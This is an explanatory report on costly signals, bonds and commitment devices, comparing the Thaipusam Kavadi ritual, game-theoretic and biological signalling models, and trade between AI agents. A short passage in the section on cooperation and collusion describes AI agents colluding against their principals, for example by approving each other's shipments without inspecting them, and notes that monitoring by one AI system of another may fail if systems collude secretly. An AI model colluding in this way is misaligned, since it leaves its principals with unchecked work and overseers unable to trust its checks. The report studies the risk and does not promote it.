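# Costly Commitment Signals and Cooperation Among AI Agents

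## What costly signals and commitment devices are

A costly signal is a sacrifice, made in advance and never recovered, that others take as evidence about whoever made it. A commitment device is an arrangement that changes what a party can do later, or what it gains by doing it. Examples include a contract with a penalty clause and a deposit that the holder keeps if the depositor breaks a promise. Scholars of religion use costly signals to explain why some communities ask their members to fast, endure pain or give large gifts. Artificial intelligence researchers study both costly signals and commitment devices as ways for software systems with different owners to trust one another.

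The Thaipusam Kavadi is a demanding ritual that Tamil Hindus in Mauritius perform in January or February. *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius* (Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues, 2025) describes ten days of vegetarian fasting, abstinence and prayer before the procession. Devotees then carry or pull decorated altars, the kavadi, which often weigh more than 50 kg, and many wear piercings that range from small hooks to rods. According to UConn Today's *The Puzzle of Extreme Rituals*, some walk barefoot in the tropical sun for five hours or more, others drag chariots the size of small cars by chains hooked into their skin, and they then climb 242 steep steps to the temple of the god Murugan. To an outsider, the ritual has no obvious benefit. One explanation is that the hardship deters free riders, people who take a group's benefits without contributing.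 A community whose members help one another is vulnerable to them, but someone who wants only the benefits may decide that they are not worth the pain.

The second case involves AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that acts over many steps on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Suppose two such agents buy supplies for hospitals in different countries. One hospital has too many surgical gloves and too few syringes, and the other has the reverse. The agents find each other online and agree on a swap within seconds. They have never dealt with each other before and do not expect to again. One has to ship first, and the other will already have the first hospital's goods when its turn to ship comes.

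The swap is invented, but agents of this kind already negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a week-long market in its San Francisco office. Agents acting for 69 employees struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and no human stepped in once the bargaining had begun. The market required little trust between strangers, because the participants were colleagues and the company had promised them beforehand that they would get to carry out the exchanges.

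The terms "agent" and "principal" predate AI agents. Lawyers use them when one party (the agent) agrees to act on behalf of another (the principal) and under its control, and economists use them to study what goes wrong when people delegate. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies both legal and economic ideas to AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with limited human involvement. In one example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user hasn't said whether the agent may cheat a supplier, and the supplier has no way to find out.

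### The prisoner's dilemma and the failure of promises

Both cases are social dilemmas, situations in which each party gains by defecting, though all do better if all cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a low-stakes example in which an AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user choose later and cancel the rest. This would benefit the user, but if every diner's assistant did the same, all the diners would be worse off.

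The standard two-party version is the prisoner's dilemma. In each cell of the table, the first number is party A's benefit and the second is party B's, in arbitrary units.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

For the hospitals, cooperating means shipping. If both ship, each gets what it lacks, for a payoff of 2. If neither ships, each is left with its surplus and gets 1. If only one ships, it gets 0, and the hospital that receives its goods and keeps its own gets 3. Cheating also lowers their combined payoff, which is 4 when both ship, 3 when only one does, and 2 when neither does.

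If B ships, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B doesn't ship, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by one unit in either case, and the same is true for B, so two self-interested parties end up with 1 each when they could have had 2 each. The outcome is the same if they ship in turn. Once the first agent has shipped, the second gets 3 by keeping its goods and 2 by shipping, so it keeps them. The first agent can foresee this and never ships, because it would get 0 by shipping and 1 by not shipping.

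A promise fails in this game for two reasons. It is what game theorists call cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send and binds nobody. First, an agent that intends to ship and an agent that intends to keep everything will both write that they intend to ship, because both are better off if the other side believes them, so the receiver can't tell them apart. Second, a hospital that did believe the promise would still face the choice between 3 and 2. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) makes the second point in general form, explaining that the players already know everything about the game, so better understanding or communication would not help them.

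Cheap talk is useful in other situations. If the two agents only had to agree on a delivery hour, neither would have any reason to lie about the hour it had picked. Dafoe and colleagues write that such talk generally works better the more closely the parties' preferences align. In the swap, the parties' interests diverge exactly where one of them needs to believe the other.

### Three remedies

Besides talking, a party can reveal what it is like, change what it will gain, or change what it wants.

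Revealing one's preferences helps only if parties' preferences differ, and in the table everyone prefers 3 to 2. Suppose instead that some parties dislike betraying a cooperative partner enough to take 2 units off the reward for doing it. One-sided cheating is then worth 1 to them, which is less than the 2 they get from mutual cooperation. They still want to avoid shipping and receiving nothing. If the other side cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* on average, while defecting is worth 1 whatever the other side does, so a party of this kind cooperates when *p* is above one half. Two such parties can still cheat each other because neither knows the other's preferences.

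A costly signal acts on *p*. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a student's grades, which can be credible evidence of certain aptitudes and interests. For this to work, sending the signal has to be harder for parties that lack the signalled trait, or benefit them less. Otherwise both kinds of party send it, or neither does, and observers learn nothing. Kundtová Klocová and colleagues point out that ritual may not meet this condition, because a free rider can take part in one and collect the benefits afterwards. Any signalling account of the Kavadi has to explain why free riders mostly stay away.

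Changing what a party stands to gain works regardless of its character. A bond is a deposit that its owner recovers after good conduct and loses after bad. If each hospital deposits a bond of 1.5 units with someone they both trust, cheating while the other cooperates brings 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Cheating when the other also cheats brings 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is less than the 0 from shipping. Any bond larger than 1 has this effect, because without a bond a hospital gains exactly 1 by cheating, whatever the other does. An honest party gets the whole bond back, whereas honest and dishonest parties alike lose what they spend on a costly signal. The bond's holder must be able to find out who shipped.

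Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" commitment devices, which alter incentives in this way, from "hard" ones, which remove an option altogether, as an invading force does when it burns its boats. They also show why the form of the commitment matters. If A binds itself to ship no matter what B does, B takes the 3. If A binds itself to ship if and only if B ships, B must choose between 2 and 1, so it ships. Legal contracts secure many commitments between people, but Hammond and colleagues describe the contractual obligations of AI agents as legally underdeveloped. This is one reason for the interest in contracts and mediators built for software.

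Some of the infrastructure for commitments between agents is already commercially available. The payment network Mastercard (2026) has introduced a service for agents that pay one another, with spending limits that the system enforces and guaranteed settlement. Guaranteed settlement covers the payment, but not whether the goods arrive or are of good quality.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) follows a common division of cooperation failures into information problems, where parties know too little or believe something false, and commitment problems, where they cannot bind themselves even when everyone has full information. Signals address information problems, and bonds address commitment problems. Dafoe and colleagues note that the two problems often occur together in practice, and that a solution to one can substitute for a solution to the other. For example, an agent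 that readily posts a large bond also reveals something about its plans.

A more fundamental approach is to change what a party wants. People who have been through something hard together may come to care about one another, and then the payoff of 3 for cheating loses its appeal. For AI agents, the counterpart is training. Hammond and colleagues cite simulations in which learning agents cooperated more once their designers had given them an aversion to inequality or made them care more about future rewards. They doubt that anyone can always adjust agents' objectives, and an approach that relies on doing so is unlikely to help when self-interested companies build their agents independently. The hospital with the gloves also cannot see how somebody else trained the agent with the syringes, so even a thoroughly decent agent still has to prove that it is decent.

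### Why ritual is hard evidence to read

A painful ritual may do all three things at once: show the community who is committed, give participants something to lose, and change the people who go through it. Participants may have something to lose because a good name that took years of processions to earn works rather like a bond. Dafoe and colleagues describe reputation as an asset that its owner can put up as collateral.

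*Extreme Rituals Promote Prosociality* (2013) reports the best-known result from the Kavadi, which shows how hard it is to separate signalling from other explanations. People who had performed the painful rite gave more to charity than people who had performed a milder one, but so did relatives and friends who had only watched. Signalling alone does not explain this, because the gifts were anonymous and the onlookers had not endured the pain. Perhaps the ritual made people generous, or perhaps generous families are the ones that take part.

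There is also evidence that a cost can affect the person who bears it. In *The Martyrdom Effect*, Olivola and Shafir (2011) ran five experiments, one with real money and pain, and found that people were more willing to contribute to a cause when they expected contributing to be painful and effortful rather than easy and enjoyable.

If the hooks and the fasting matter because they show who is committed, a payment that an AI agent's principal cannot recover might serve the same purpose. If they matter because they change the people involved, such a payment imposes a loss without the change that produced the cooperation.

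### Cooperation and collusion

The table counts only the payoffs to the two parties, but their cooperation can harm others. In the original prisoner's dilemma story, police question two suspects separately, and the suspects "cooperate" by both staying silent. The same payoffs fit two sellers who agree to keep prices high. Each gets 2 if both keep the agreement, and one that secretly undercuts the other gets 3. A bond that keeps two hospitals honest would enforce a price-fixing agreement just as well.

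Parties cooperate when they act together to do better than they could apart. Collusion is cooperation between agents at the expense of their principals or of third parties. Many definitions add further conditions. Hammond and colleagues report that the word generally refers to secretive cooperation at others' expense, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a coordinated deviation from prescribed rules or norms to gain an advantage at others' expense. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) compares several definitions, ranging from one that requires a secret agreement, an intention to work together and a victim to one that requires only that agents act to benefit jointly at a victim's expense.

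The shorter version suits AI agents better. Hammond and colleagues observe that it is hard to say what a simple trading algorithm intends. Existing law may not forbid what the algorithm does, but the customer who overpays still loses money. However, the shorter version also covers cases that few people would call collusion, such as when two firms jointly develop a better product and a rival loses sales. Dafoe and colleagues treat harm to those outside a cooperating group as a distinct downside of cooperation, and they leave open when greater skill at cooperating benefits society on balance. Doubtful cases also require asking what the market, or the principal's instructions, were meant to protect.

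Agents can also collude against their own principals. If each hospital told its agent to inspect the other's shipment, the two agents could agree to approve both shipments without inspecting them, saving themselves work but leaving both hospitals with unchecked goods. Several proposed AI safety methods also rely on one system to check another, and Hammond and colleagues warn that these methods may not be enough if the systems learn to collude without anyone's knowledge.

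### The order of the evidence

The report starts with formal models because they specify when a cost can distinguish committed parties from the rest, though they cannot show that any real group meets those conditions. Next are studies of religious communities, which involve real groups and high stakes, but whose members mostly chose their own sacrifices. In experiments with people, researchers can decide who faces which cost, but usually for small sums and a short time. The report then covers cases in which costly requirements failed or did harm, followed by the work on AI agents, which is the newest. Researchers in that area have to establish how much of the earlier findings applies to agents that have no bodies and that their owners can copy at will.

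## Signalling models: when a cost separates the committed from the rest

A costly signal must be harder or less rewarding for uncommitted people, and economists and biologists have stated this requirement as an exact condition on costs and benefits. Suppose a community admits everyone who performs a certain rite and no one else. Some applicants are committed, meaning they will cooperate once inside, and the rest are free riders. Let *B* be the value of membership to a committed applicant and *C* the cost of the rite to that applicant, and let *b* and *c* be the same quantities for a free rider.

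A committed applicant performs the rite if *B* − *C* is above zero. A free rider stays away if *b* − *c* is below zero. If both conditions hold, the result is a separating equilibrium, in which committed and uncommitted parties act differently, so observers can tell them apart. It is an equilibrium because nobody would gain by changing their own behaviour while everyone else carried on as before. The alternative is pooling, in which both kinds act alike and observers learn nothing from the act.

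### Same benefit, different costs

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked through the case where the costs differ. Some workers produce 1 unit for an employer and others produce 2, and the employer can't tell which is which when hiring. Reaching education level *y* costs a less productive worker *y*, in money and effort, and a more productive worker only *y*/2. In the example, education doesn't make anyone more productive.

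Suppose the employer pays 2 to workers whose education reaches some threshold and 1 to the rest, so reaching the threshold raises any worker's wage by 1. Reaching it costs less productive workers an amount equal to the threshold, and more productive workers half that. If the threshold is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers gain by reaching it, so it sorts the workers perfectly. The employer's belief that educated workers produce more is then correct, although their education taught them nothing useful.

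A threshold of 1.9 sorts no better than one of 1.1 and uses up more resources. Spence showed that two equally able groups could settle at different thresholds, for example men at 1.1 and women at 1.9, even if the employer is not prejudiced. The more productive women would then have to signal more than equally productive men to earn the same wage. Signalling can even leave everyone worse off. If half the workers are of each kind and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, the less productive get 1, and the more productive get 2 minus a signalling cost of more than 0.5, so both groups end up below 1.5.

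Pooling can be just as durable. Suppose the employer pays 1.5 to workers who reach an education threshold of 0.4 and 1 to those who do not. Everyone then gets the education, because skipping it would lose a worker 0.5 in wages and save at most 0.4. The employer learns nothing from the requirement, but any worker who ignored it would be worse off. A community could likewise keep up a rite that all its members perform, even though it does not distinguish one member from another.

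The biological counterpart is the handicap principle, which Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. He argued that a peacock's train is reliable evidence of quality because only a high-quality male can bear the cost of producing it. Other biologists disputed the idea until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990, in which each additional unit of display costs a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. Grafen concluded that any trait that signals quality "must be a handicap", and *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* quotes this statement as the turning point in the idea's acceptance.

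### Same cost, different benefits

There is no obvious reason why a hook through the skin should hurt a free rider more than a devotee. Faith may make the pain easier to bear, but a signalling account of ritual usually has to work even without that effect. The ritual can then separate devotees from free riders only if membership is worth more to devotees.

Suppose it is worth 10 to a committed person and 4 to a free rider, and the rite costs both the same.

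| Cost of the rite | Committed person's net gain | Free rider's net gain | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 | Both |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | Only the committed |
| 9 | 1 | −5 | Only the committed |
| 11 | −1 | −7 | Nobody |

Any cost between 4 and 10 separates the two. Below 4 both pay and above 10 nobody does, so the rite reveals nothing in either case. The limits also move with the value of membership. If the community starts to offer more to everyone, and membership comes to be worth 6 to a free rider, a rite that costs 5 no longer keeps free riders out. (Models of religious groups as clubs, which the next section covers, treat the value of membership as something that the sacrifice itself can change.)

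It may seem odd that membership should be worth less to free riders, who take the benefits and give nothing back. In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, cheating a cooperative partner brings 3 and cooperating with one brings 2. A free rider therefore gains more than a committed person from being trusted in a single exchange, so any cost that deters free riders also deters committed people.

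Repeated exchanges can reverse the order, making membership worth more to committed people than to free riders. Suppose outsiders cheat one another and earn 1 per exchange. A committed member who stays for ten exchanges earns 2 each time, or 10 more in total than an outsider. A free rider earns 3 each time, but if members notice and expel cheats after two exchanges, the extra gain is only 4. The example assumes that free riders won't keep up the duties of membership for long, since otherwise they would gain more by cooperating for all ten exchanges. If members needed six exchanges to notice, a free rider would gain 12, and no entry rite could deter free riders without also deterring committed people. A painful entry rite therefore works only if the community can catch cheats quickly after they join, or if committed people value something about membership, such as worship or company, that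 free riders don't.

### What the members gain and what the cost destroys

The people who observe a signal must also gain from acting on it. Suppose an existing member gains 2 from dealing with a committed newcomer and loses 3 from dealing with a free rider. If a newcomer is committed with probability *q*, the member's expected gain is 2*q* − 3(1 − *q*), or 5*q* − 3, which is positive only if *q* is above 0.6. When half of all applicants are committed, the expected gain is −0.5, so members do best to turn everyone away. A separating rite raises *q* to 1 for anyone who performs it, so a member can expect to gain 2 from dealing with that person.

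The rite doesn't have to keep out every free rider. Real free riders will differ in how much they want to get in, and some may perform it. If 50 of 100 applicants are committed and the rest are free riders, the members can admit everyone who performs the rite as long as no more than 33 free riders do. If 33 do, then 50 of the 83 performers are committed, which is just above 60%.

The cost of the rite is still a loss. If the members could tell who was committed without a rite, the 50 committed applicants would gain 10 each and the members would gain 2 from each of them, for a total of 600. A rite that costs each applicant 5 uses up 250 of this, or 42%. One that costs 9 uses up 75% and sorts applicants no better. Even a cost just above 4, the lowest that works, uses up a third of the gain. But the remaining 400 is much better than turning everyone away, which yields nothing.

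The comparison changes if the members would have trusted newcomers without the rite. With 70 committed people among 100 applicants, a member can expect to gain 0.5 per newcomer, so it makes sense to admit everybody. The committed applicants then gain 700, the free riders 120 and the members 50, a total of 870. With a rite that costs 5, the committed gain 350, the members 140 and the free riders nothing, a total of 490. The members prefer the rite because only the newcomers bear its cost, which halves what each committed newcomer gains by joining.

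### Cooperation as the signal

A sacrifice is less wasteful if it does something useful. *Costly Signaling and Cooperation* (Gintis, Smith and Bowles, 2001) models a group of perhaps 10 to 100 people in which anyone can benefit all the others at a personal cost, for example by sharing a large catch or helping to defend the camp. The model has no repeated dealings, so nobody can expect a favour in return, and nobody contributes without some further incentive.

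The further incentive is the choice of allies. People differ in a hidden quality, and contributing costs a high-quality person *c* and a low-quality person a larger amount, *c*′. Each member then picks an ally (a mate or a political partner, say), and would rather have a high-quality one. Being picked is worth *s* each time. If only high-quality people contribute, and they make up a share *p* of the group, the whole group chooses among that share, and each contributor attracts 1/*p* members on average. Contributing therefore brings *s*/*p*, and the two kinds separate if

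*c* < *s*/*p* < *c*′.

Take *s* = 3, *c* = 6 and *c*′ = 12. If the high-quality share of the group, *p*, is 30%, contributing brings 10, so only high-quality people contribute. If it is 60%, the allies are spread among too many contributors and each gets only 5, less than the cost of 6. If it is 20%, contributing brings 15, which exceeds even the low-quality cost of 12, so low-quality people contribute too. High quality must therefore be neither too common nor too rare. The 4-to-10 example has no such restriction because the value of membership there doesn't depend on how many others qualify. Gintis and colleagues also give the version that fits ritual, in which everyone faces the same cost but allies are worth more to high-quality people. The cost must then lie between the two values, each divided by *p*.

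Their model explains how self-interested people could come to provide for a group, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. It is normally also stable for nobody to signal or look for signals, so a group needs some accident or earlier habit, such as cooperation among relatives, to get signalling started. The model also works when the signal helps nobody. People can demonstrate strength by bullying their neighbours, or wealth by destroying surplus goods, as in some competitive potlatches (ceremonial feasts) among the Kwakiutl.

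Gintis and colleagues give several reasons why useful signals may still prevail. One is that they attract an audience. Young Meriam men, in the Torres Strait, tend to build reputations as hunters by providing turtles for public feasts, and 54 such feasts drew about 175 people on average. Another reason is that a person who is generous in public may also be a more generous ally in private. This second reason matters most for trust, but they add it to the model as an assumption. A successful turtle hunt is good evidence of skill, but a skilled hunter can still cheat a partner.

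### Whether honest signallers have to pay

In the same model, an honest signaller's cost can be zero or even negative, as long as signalling would cost low-quality people more than they would gain from it. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, based a general objection to the handicap principle on this point. They argued that signals are kept honest by the cost a sender would face for sending the wrong one. The signals that honest senders actually use can cost close to nothing.

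In the simplest example given by Lachmann and colleagues, a signal is free for anyone who claims no more than their true quality and lethal for anyone who claims more, so everyone is honest and no one incurs a cost. They acknowledge that real costs are unlikely to be so drastic, but show that smooth cost functions can have nearly the same effect if they rise steeply enough just above the signaller's true quality. *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, an earlier paper by Bergstrom and Lachmann, found cost-free honest signals in a standard model of signalling between relatives. These signals left all participants better off than the costly ones that others had studied.

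Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, gave a general proof. Imagine a chick that begs for food. Let *B*(*z*) be the benefit to the chick of receiving an amount *z*, and let *ẑ* be the amount that its parent does best to give to a chick in that condition. Begging also affects the chick in other ways, and *T*(*z*) stands for the sum of these effects. The chick has no reason to exaggerate if *B* + *T* is highest at *ẑ*. Számadó and colleagues show that this happens whenever *T* has the form

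*T*(*z*) = *D* − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

with *ε* above zero. The second term cancels the slope of *B* at *ẑ*, so the chick gains nothing from a slightly larger claim. The third makes the total fall away on either side. *D* is what an honest chick loses or gains by signalling, and it shifts the whole curve up or down without moving the peak. It can therefore be negative, zero or positive, and measuring it does not reveal whether the signal is honest. If the benefit and the other effects multiply instead of adding up, the terms are no longer independent in this way, but honest signals that cost nothing are still possible.

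Számadó and colleagues attribute Grafen's opposite conclusion to two additional assumptions: that a stronger signal always costs more, and that the lowest-quality senders send no signal and bear no cost. They also point out that peacocks with longer trains take off faster, which is hard to reconcile with the train being a handicap. The handicap principle had nonetheless become the most popular explanation of honest signals, according to *The Handicap Principle*, a review whose subtitle calls it "an erroneous hypothesis".

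The objection is mathematically sound, but some rituals still have to be costly. Lachmann and colleagues accept that honest signals will be costly where the cost does not depend on the sender's condition. Begging may be such a case, if its main cost is that the noise attracts predators. The rite in the 4-to-10 example is another. As long as it costs everyone the same, it has to cost committed people more than 4 to keep free riders out. The cost to honest people can fall only if cheats face a cost that others don't, which requires somebody to find out who cheated.

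Lachmann and colleagues illustrate the difference with two birds. A peahen can't check a male's genetic quality before she mates, or punish him if the chicks turn out badly. A male sparrow's black bib indicates fighting ability and takes almost no resources to grow. Other sparrows can test that ability by picking a fight, and they attack birds that are weaker than their bibs indicate. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect signals to be costly only where interests differ and receivers can't verify the claim.

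This gives anyone designing an admission rule a choice between a burden at entry and a later penalty. In the example, suppose the community drops the rite and instead fines cheats, catching half of them. The fine must exceed 8 so that a free rider's expected loss exceeds the 4 that membership is worth. If the community also fines 5% of its honest members by mistake, a fine of 8 means each of them loses 0.4 on average, a tenth of what they would lose to the least burdensome rite that separates them from free riders. More generally, an honest member's expected loss is 4 times the rate of mistaken fines, divided by the rate at which the community catches cheats. This loss stays below 4 as long as the community fines a larger share of cheats than of honest members.

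This calculation leaves out the expense of checking and assumes that people have enough to lose. If the community caught only one cheat in ten, the fine would have to exceed 40, and someone who owned less than that could ignore it. A bond, covered in a later section, deals with that problem by collecting the money first.

A socially imposed penalty depends on what the receiver thinks the sender signalled, so mistakes can penalise honest senders. If sparrows often misread bibs, even honest birds get into costly fights, so Lachmann and colleagues expect selection to favour precise signals. However, these penalties are harder to erode than production costs because others impose them. Senders who bear the cost of making a signal have every reason to look for a less costly way to make it, and the signal may stop working once they find one.

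The dispute also affects how to interpret fieldwork. Cronk, who applied animal signalling theory to human behaviour, stressed that not every honest signal is costly and that not every cost a signaller bears serves to keep the signal honest. Finding that a ritual is costly therefore does not show that it works as a signal. A more informative test is whether free riders would lose more than they gained by performing it.

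### Burning money under a rule fixed in advance

Economists call a purely wasteful signal "burning money". In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) found a way to signal with much less waste. They model a country that holds something a rival wants. The country may be resolved, meaning it would fight if attacked, or unresolved, meaning it would back down. Before the rival decides whether to attack, the country can spend money visibly, for instance on military exercises.

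Without any prior commitment, the usual separating condition requires a resolved country to spend enough that an unresolved one wouldn't copy it. The minimum is the value of the territory to an unresolved country multiplied by the probability that a convincing show of resolve would stop the rival. In one of the numerical examples, those figures are 0.8 and 0.4, so the minimum is 0.32.

Now suppose the country can bind itself to a rule before it learns whether it will be resolved, and the rival can see the rule. The rule sets what the country will spend in each case. An unresolved country can no longer imitate a resolved one, because it must follow the rule. Spending in the two cases only has to look different, so the smallest visible expenditure is enough, which is 0.1 in the illustration.

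The country can save even more by choosing which type spends. If it is more likely than not to be resolved, the cheapest rule is to spend nothing when resolved and 0.1 when unresolved, so burning money becomes a sign of weakness. With an 80% chance of being resolved, average spending is 0.256 without commitment, 0.08 if the rule makes the resolved country pay, and 0.02 if it makes the unresolved one pay. The rival learns the same thing in all three cases, and war is equally likely.

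These savings depend on the rule being binding. An unresolved country that follows the reversed rule pays to announce that it will back down, so it would break the rule if it could. Sawada and colleagues suggest laws and automated algorithms as ways to prevent this. Timing matters just as much, because someone who already intends to free ride has no reason to accept a rule that will expose them. The result is therefore of little use to a community judging applicants who know their own intentions, but more useful where an organisation can fix a procedure before anyone knows what it will reveal. It also means that an outsider who sees the expenditure but not the rule can't tell whether it indicates strength or weakness.

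Sawada and colleagues compare burning money with "burning bridges", in which a country stakes its reputation on a threat and suffers only if it backs down. In the same illustration, a reputational loss of at least 0.53 stops an unresolved country from bluffing. A resolved country would fight and so never incurs the loss, making its threat an example of the cheap honest signal that Lachmann and colleagues described. If the available loss is too small, unresolved countries bluff, and rivals sometimes challenge a country that does fight. A large enough loss can push even an unresolved country into a war it would rather have avoided.

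### Signals that reveal nothing about the sender

In all the models so far, a signal is useful because it reveals something already true of the sender. In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026) simulated a population in which signals have no fixed meaning. Its 1,800 simulated agents followed simple rules and were not AI agents in the sense of this report. They could choose among 100 signals, each with a cost between 0 and 0.5 that was the same for every agent. Each agent inherited a tendency to send particular signals and a list of the signals it would respond to by cooperating.

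In every generation, the simulation paired the agents at random for a single game. Agents with higher payoffs, net of the cost of their signals, were more likely to have offspring, and occasional mutations altered the offspring's signals or responses. Abolhasani and colleagues ran the simulation for 100,000 generations on each of three games. The table gives the payoff to one player.

| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
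|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would like the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by catching a stag together, and the only reason to defect is fear that the other will.

Cooperation became nearly complete in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, it survived but remained less common than defection. The most common outcome in those two games was that one agent cooperated and the other exploited it, while mutual cooperation was comparatively rare.

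Signals rose and fell in a cycle. A new signal that happened to elicit cooperation spread because it was profitable to send, even if it was not the cheapest. As it became common, defectors began sending it too, agents that cooperated with its senders did worse, and another signal replaced it. A signal's frequency depended more closely on its net payoff than on its cost. In the stag hunt, where agents gain nothing by exploiting a cooperator, the population settled on a narrow range of low-cost signals and largely stayed there. When Abolhasani and colleagues placed the agents on a grid, where they played and reproduced only among neighbours, cooperation in the two harder games rose substantially.

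The explanation for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is less certain than the simulation result. Simplified equations that tracked only population averages reproduced the results for the other two games but predicted that cooperation would collapse in this one. Abolhasani and colleagues restored cooperation in the equations by adding a bonus for cooperating with senders of rare signals, reasoning that exploiters have not yet found them. They chose the size of the bonus separately for each game and did not derive it from the agents' behaviour. The adjusted equations show that protecting rare signals from exploiters would be enough to sustain cooperation, but not how much protection the simulated agents had.

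The simulation also does not test the separating condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner's cooperation is worth 3 to a cooperator and 4 to a defector, so a cost of at most 0.5 could never deter a defector from sending a signal it expected to work. The signals served as temporary conventions about whom to help. Abolhasani and colleagues suggest that the model fits badges, styles and ritual displays that people learn from one another. They consider models of honest signalling the better guide when a display reflects a lasting difference in quality or commitment.

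The model also leaves out most of what people use to protect themselves from cheats. Its agents meet once and see only the signal, so they can't remember a partner, choose one, check a claim or punish a lie. Members of a religious community who have known one another for years can do all of these things, which may be part of what makes their rites useful as signals.

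## Models of why religious groups demand sacrifice

Religious sacrifice may reveal who is committed, as in the signalling models, but economists and anthropologists have proposed two other functions. It may lead members to give more of their time and money to the group, or it may persuade onlookers to share the belief behind it. These effects can overlap. When a churchgoer puts a large banknote in the collection plate, people nearby may trust the giver more and also become more convinced that God exists.

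### Religion as a club good

*Sacrifice and Stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992) models religion as a club good, a benefit that members produce together and from which they can exclude outsiders. In the model, each member gets more out of taking part when the others take part wholeheartedly, just as a hymn sounds better when the whole congregation sings. Members who turn up but contribute little therefore lower the quality for everyone.

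*Religious Clubs* (Carvalho, 2018) illustrates the free-rider problem with San Francisco's Summer of Love. In 1967 college students settled in one district of the city and gave away food, clothing and medical care. The next year people with no attachment to the movement came for the free food and lodging, and the movement collapsed.

A religious group can't easily reward members for effort, because devotion is hard to measure and many groups have taboos against using money as an incentive. It is much easier to see whether someone wears the prescribed clothes or refuses alcohol. In Iannaccone's model, such rules screen out people who care little about the group. They also make life outside the group less attractive, so those who remain put more into it. This second effect, called substitution, works even if the group learns nothing about its members.

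Suppose each member of a congregation has ten free hours a week. An hour given to the congregation is worth 1 to the person who gives it and 3 to the other members combined. Four outside activities take two hours each. Paid work is worth 7 per hour, seeing old friends 5, dancing 3 and playing cards 2. Each is worth more to a member than the 1 they gain from an hour given to the congregation, so members do all four and give the remaining two hours. If everyone gives the same amount, each member gets 4 for every hour given, 1 from their own effort and 3 from other people's.

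| Forbidden activities | Hours given | Value from outside | Value from the congregation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 34 | 8 | 42 |
| Cards | 4 | 30 | 16 | 46 |
| Cards and dancing | 6 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Cards, dancing and old friends | 8 | 14 | 32 | 46 |
| All four | 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

If only one member gave up dancing, that member would lose 6 and get back 2, but if everyone gave it up, each would lose 6 and get back 8. The best rule forbids cards and dancing, which are worth less than 4 per hour, and permits everything else. Forbidding everything leaves members worse off than having no rules. Iannaccone argued in 1994 that strictness has diminishing returns, in reply to Dean Kelley, an American church official who had argued in the 1970s that stricter churches are always stronger.

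The same rule also screens out people who value the congregation's activities less. Someone who values them a third as much as the others do would gain 8 by joining but lose the 10 that cards and dancing bring, so this person stays away. With no rules, this person could join without giving anything up.

The congregation can't watch its members every Saturday night, but it can require clothes that would be embarrassing to wear in a dance hall. If the clothes bring the value of dancing and cards below 1 per hour, members will choose the congregation without supervision. However, they also have to wear the clothes to work. If that lowers the value of each hour of work and friendship by 1, the total falls from 48 to 44. A loss of more than 1.5 per hour would cancel the whole benefit of the rule.

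In the club model, unlike the other two accounts, the best level of strictness depends on what members could do elsewhere. If paid work were worth only 3.5 per hour, the congregation would do slightly better by forbidding it too, for a total of 42 instead of 41. Members with good jobs can also give money, which makes their outside work useful to the group. Carvalho describes a version of the model in which groups therefore relax their rules where wages are high and tighten them where wages are low. He applies it to the emancipation of European Jews in the nineteenth century, which was followed by a liberal Reform movement in Germany and a stricter ultra-Orthodox one in Eastern Europe. This contrast fits the model, but the two regions differed in many other ways.

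Substitution also requires sacrifices that interfere with life outside the group week after week, as dress codes and dietary laws do. It explains little about the Kavadi, which lasts less than two weeks.

### Ritual as a signal of belief

The anthropologists William Irons and Richard Sosis and the scholar of religion Joseph Bulbulia developed the signalling theory of religion in the early 2000s. Irons called religion a hard-to-fake sign of commitment. On this view, a ritual lets people who already intend to cooperate find one another, and it doesn't have to change anyone.

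The separating condition requires costs or benefits to differ between believers and sceptics, and in this theory belief creates the difference. A devotee who feels a god's presence may suffer less from the hooks or resent the lost hours less. A devotee may also expect a reward that a sceptic doesn't.

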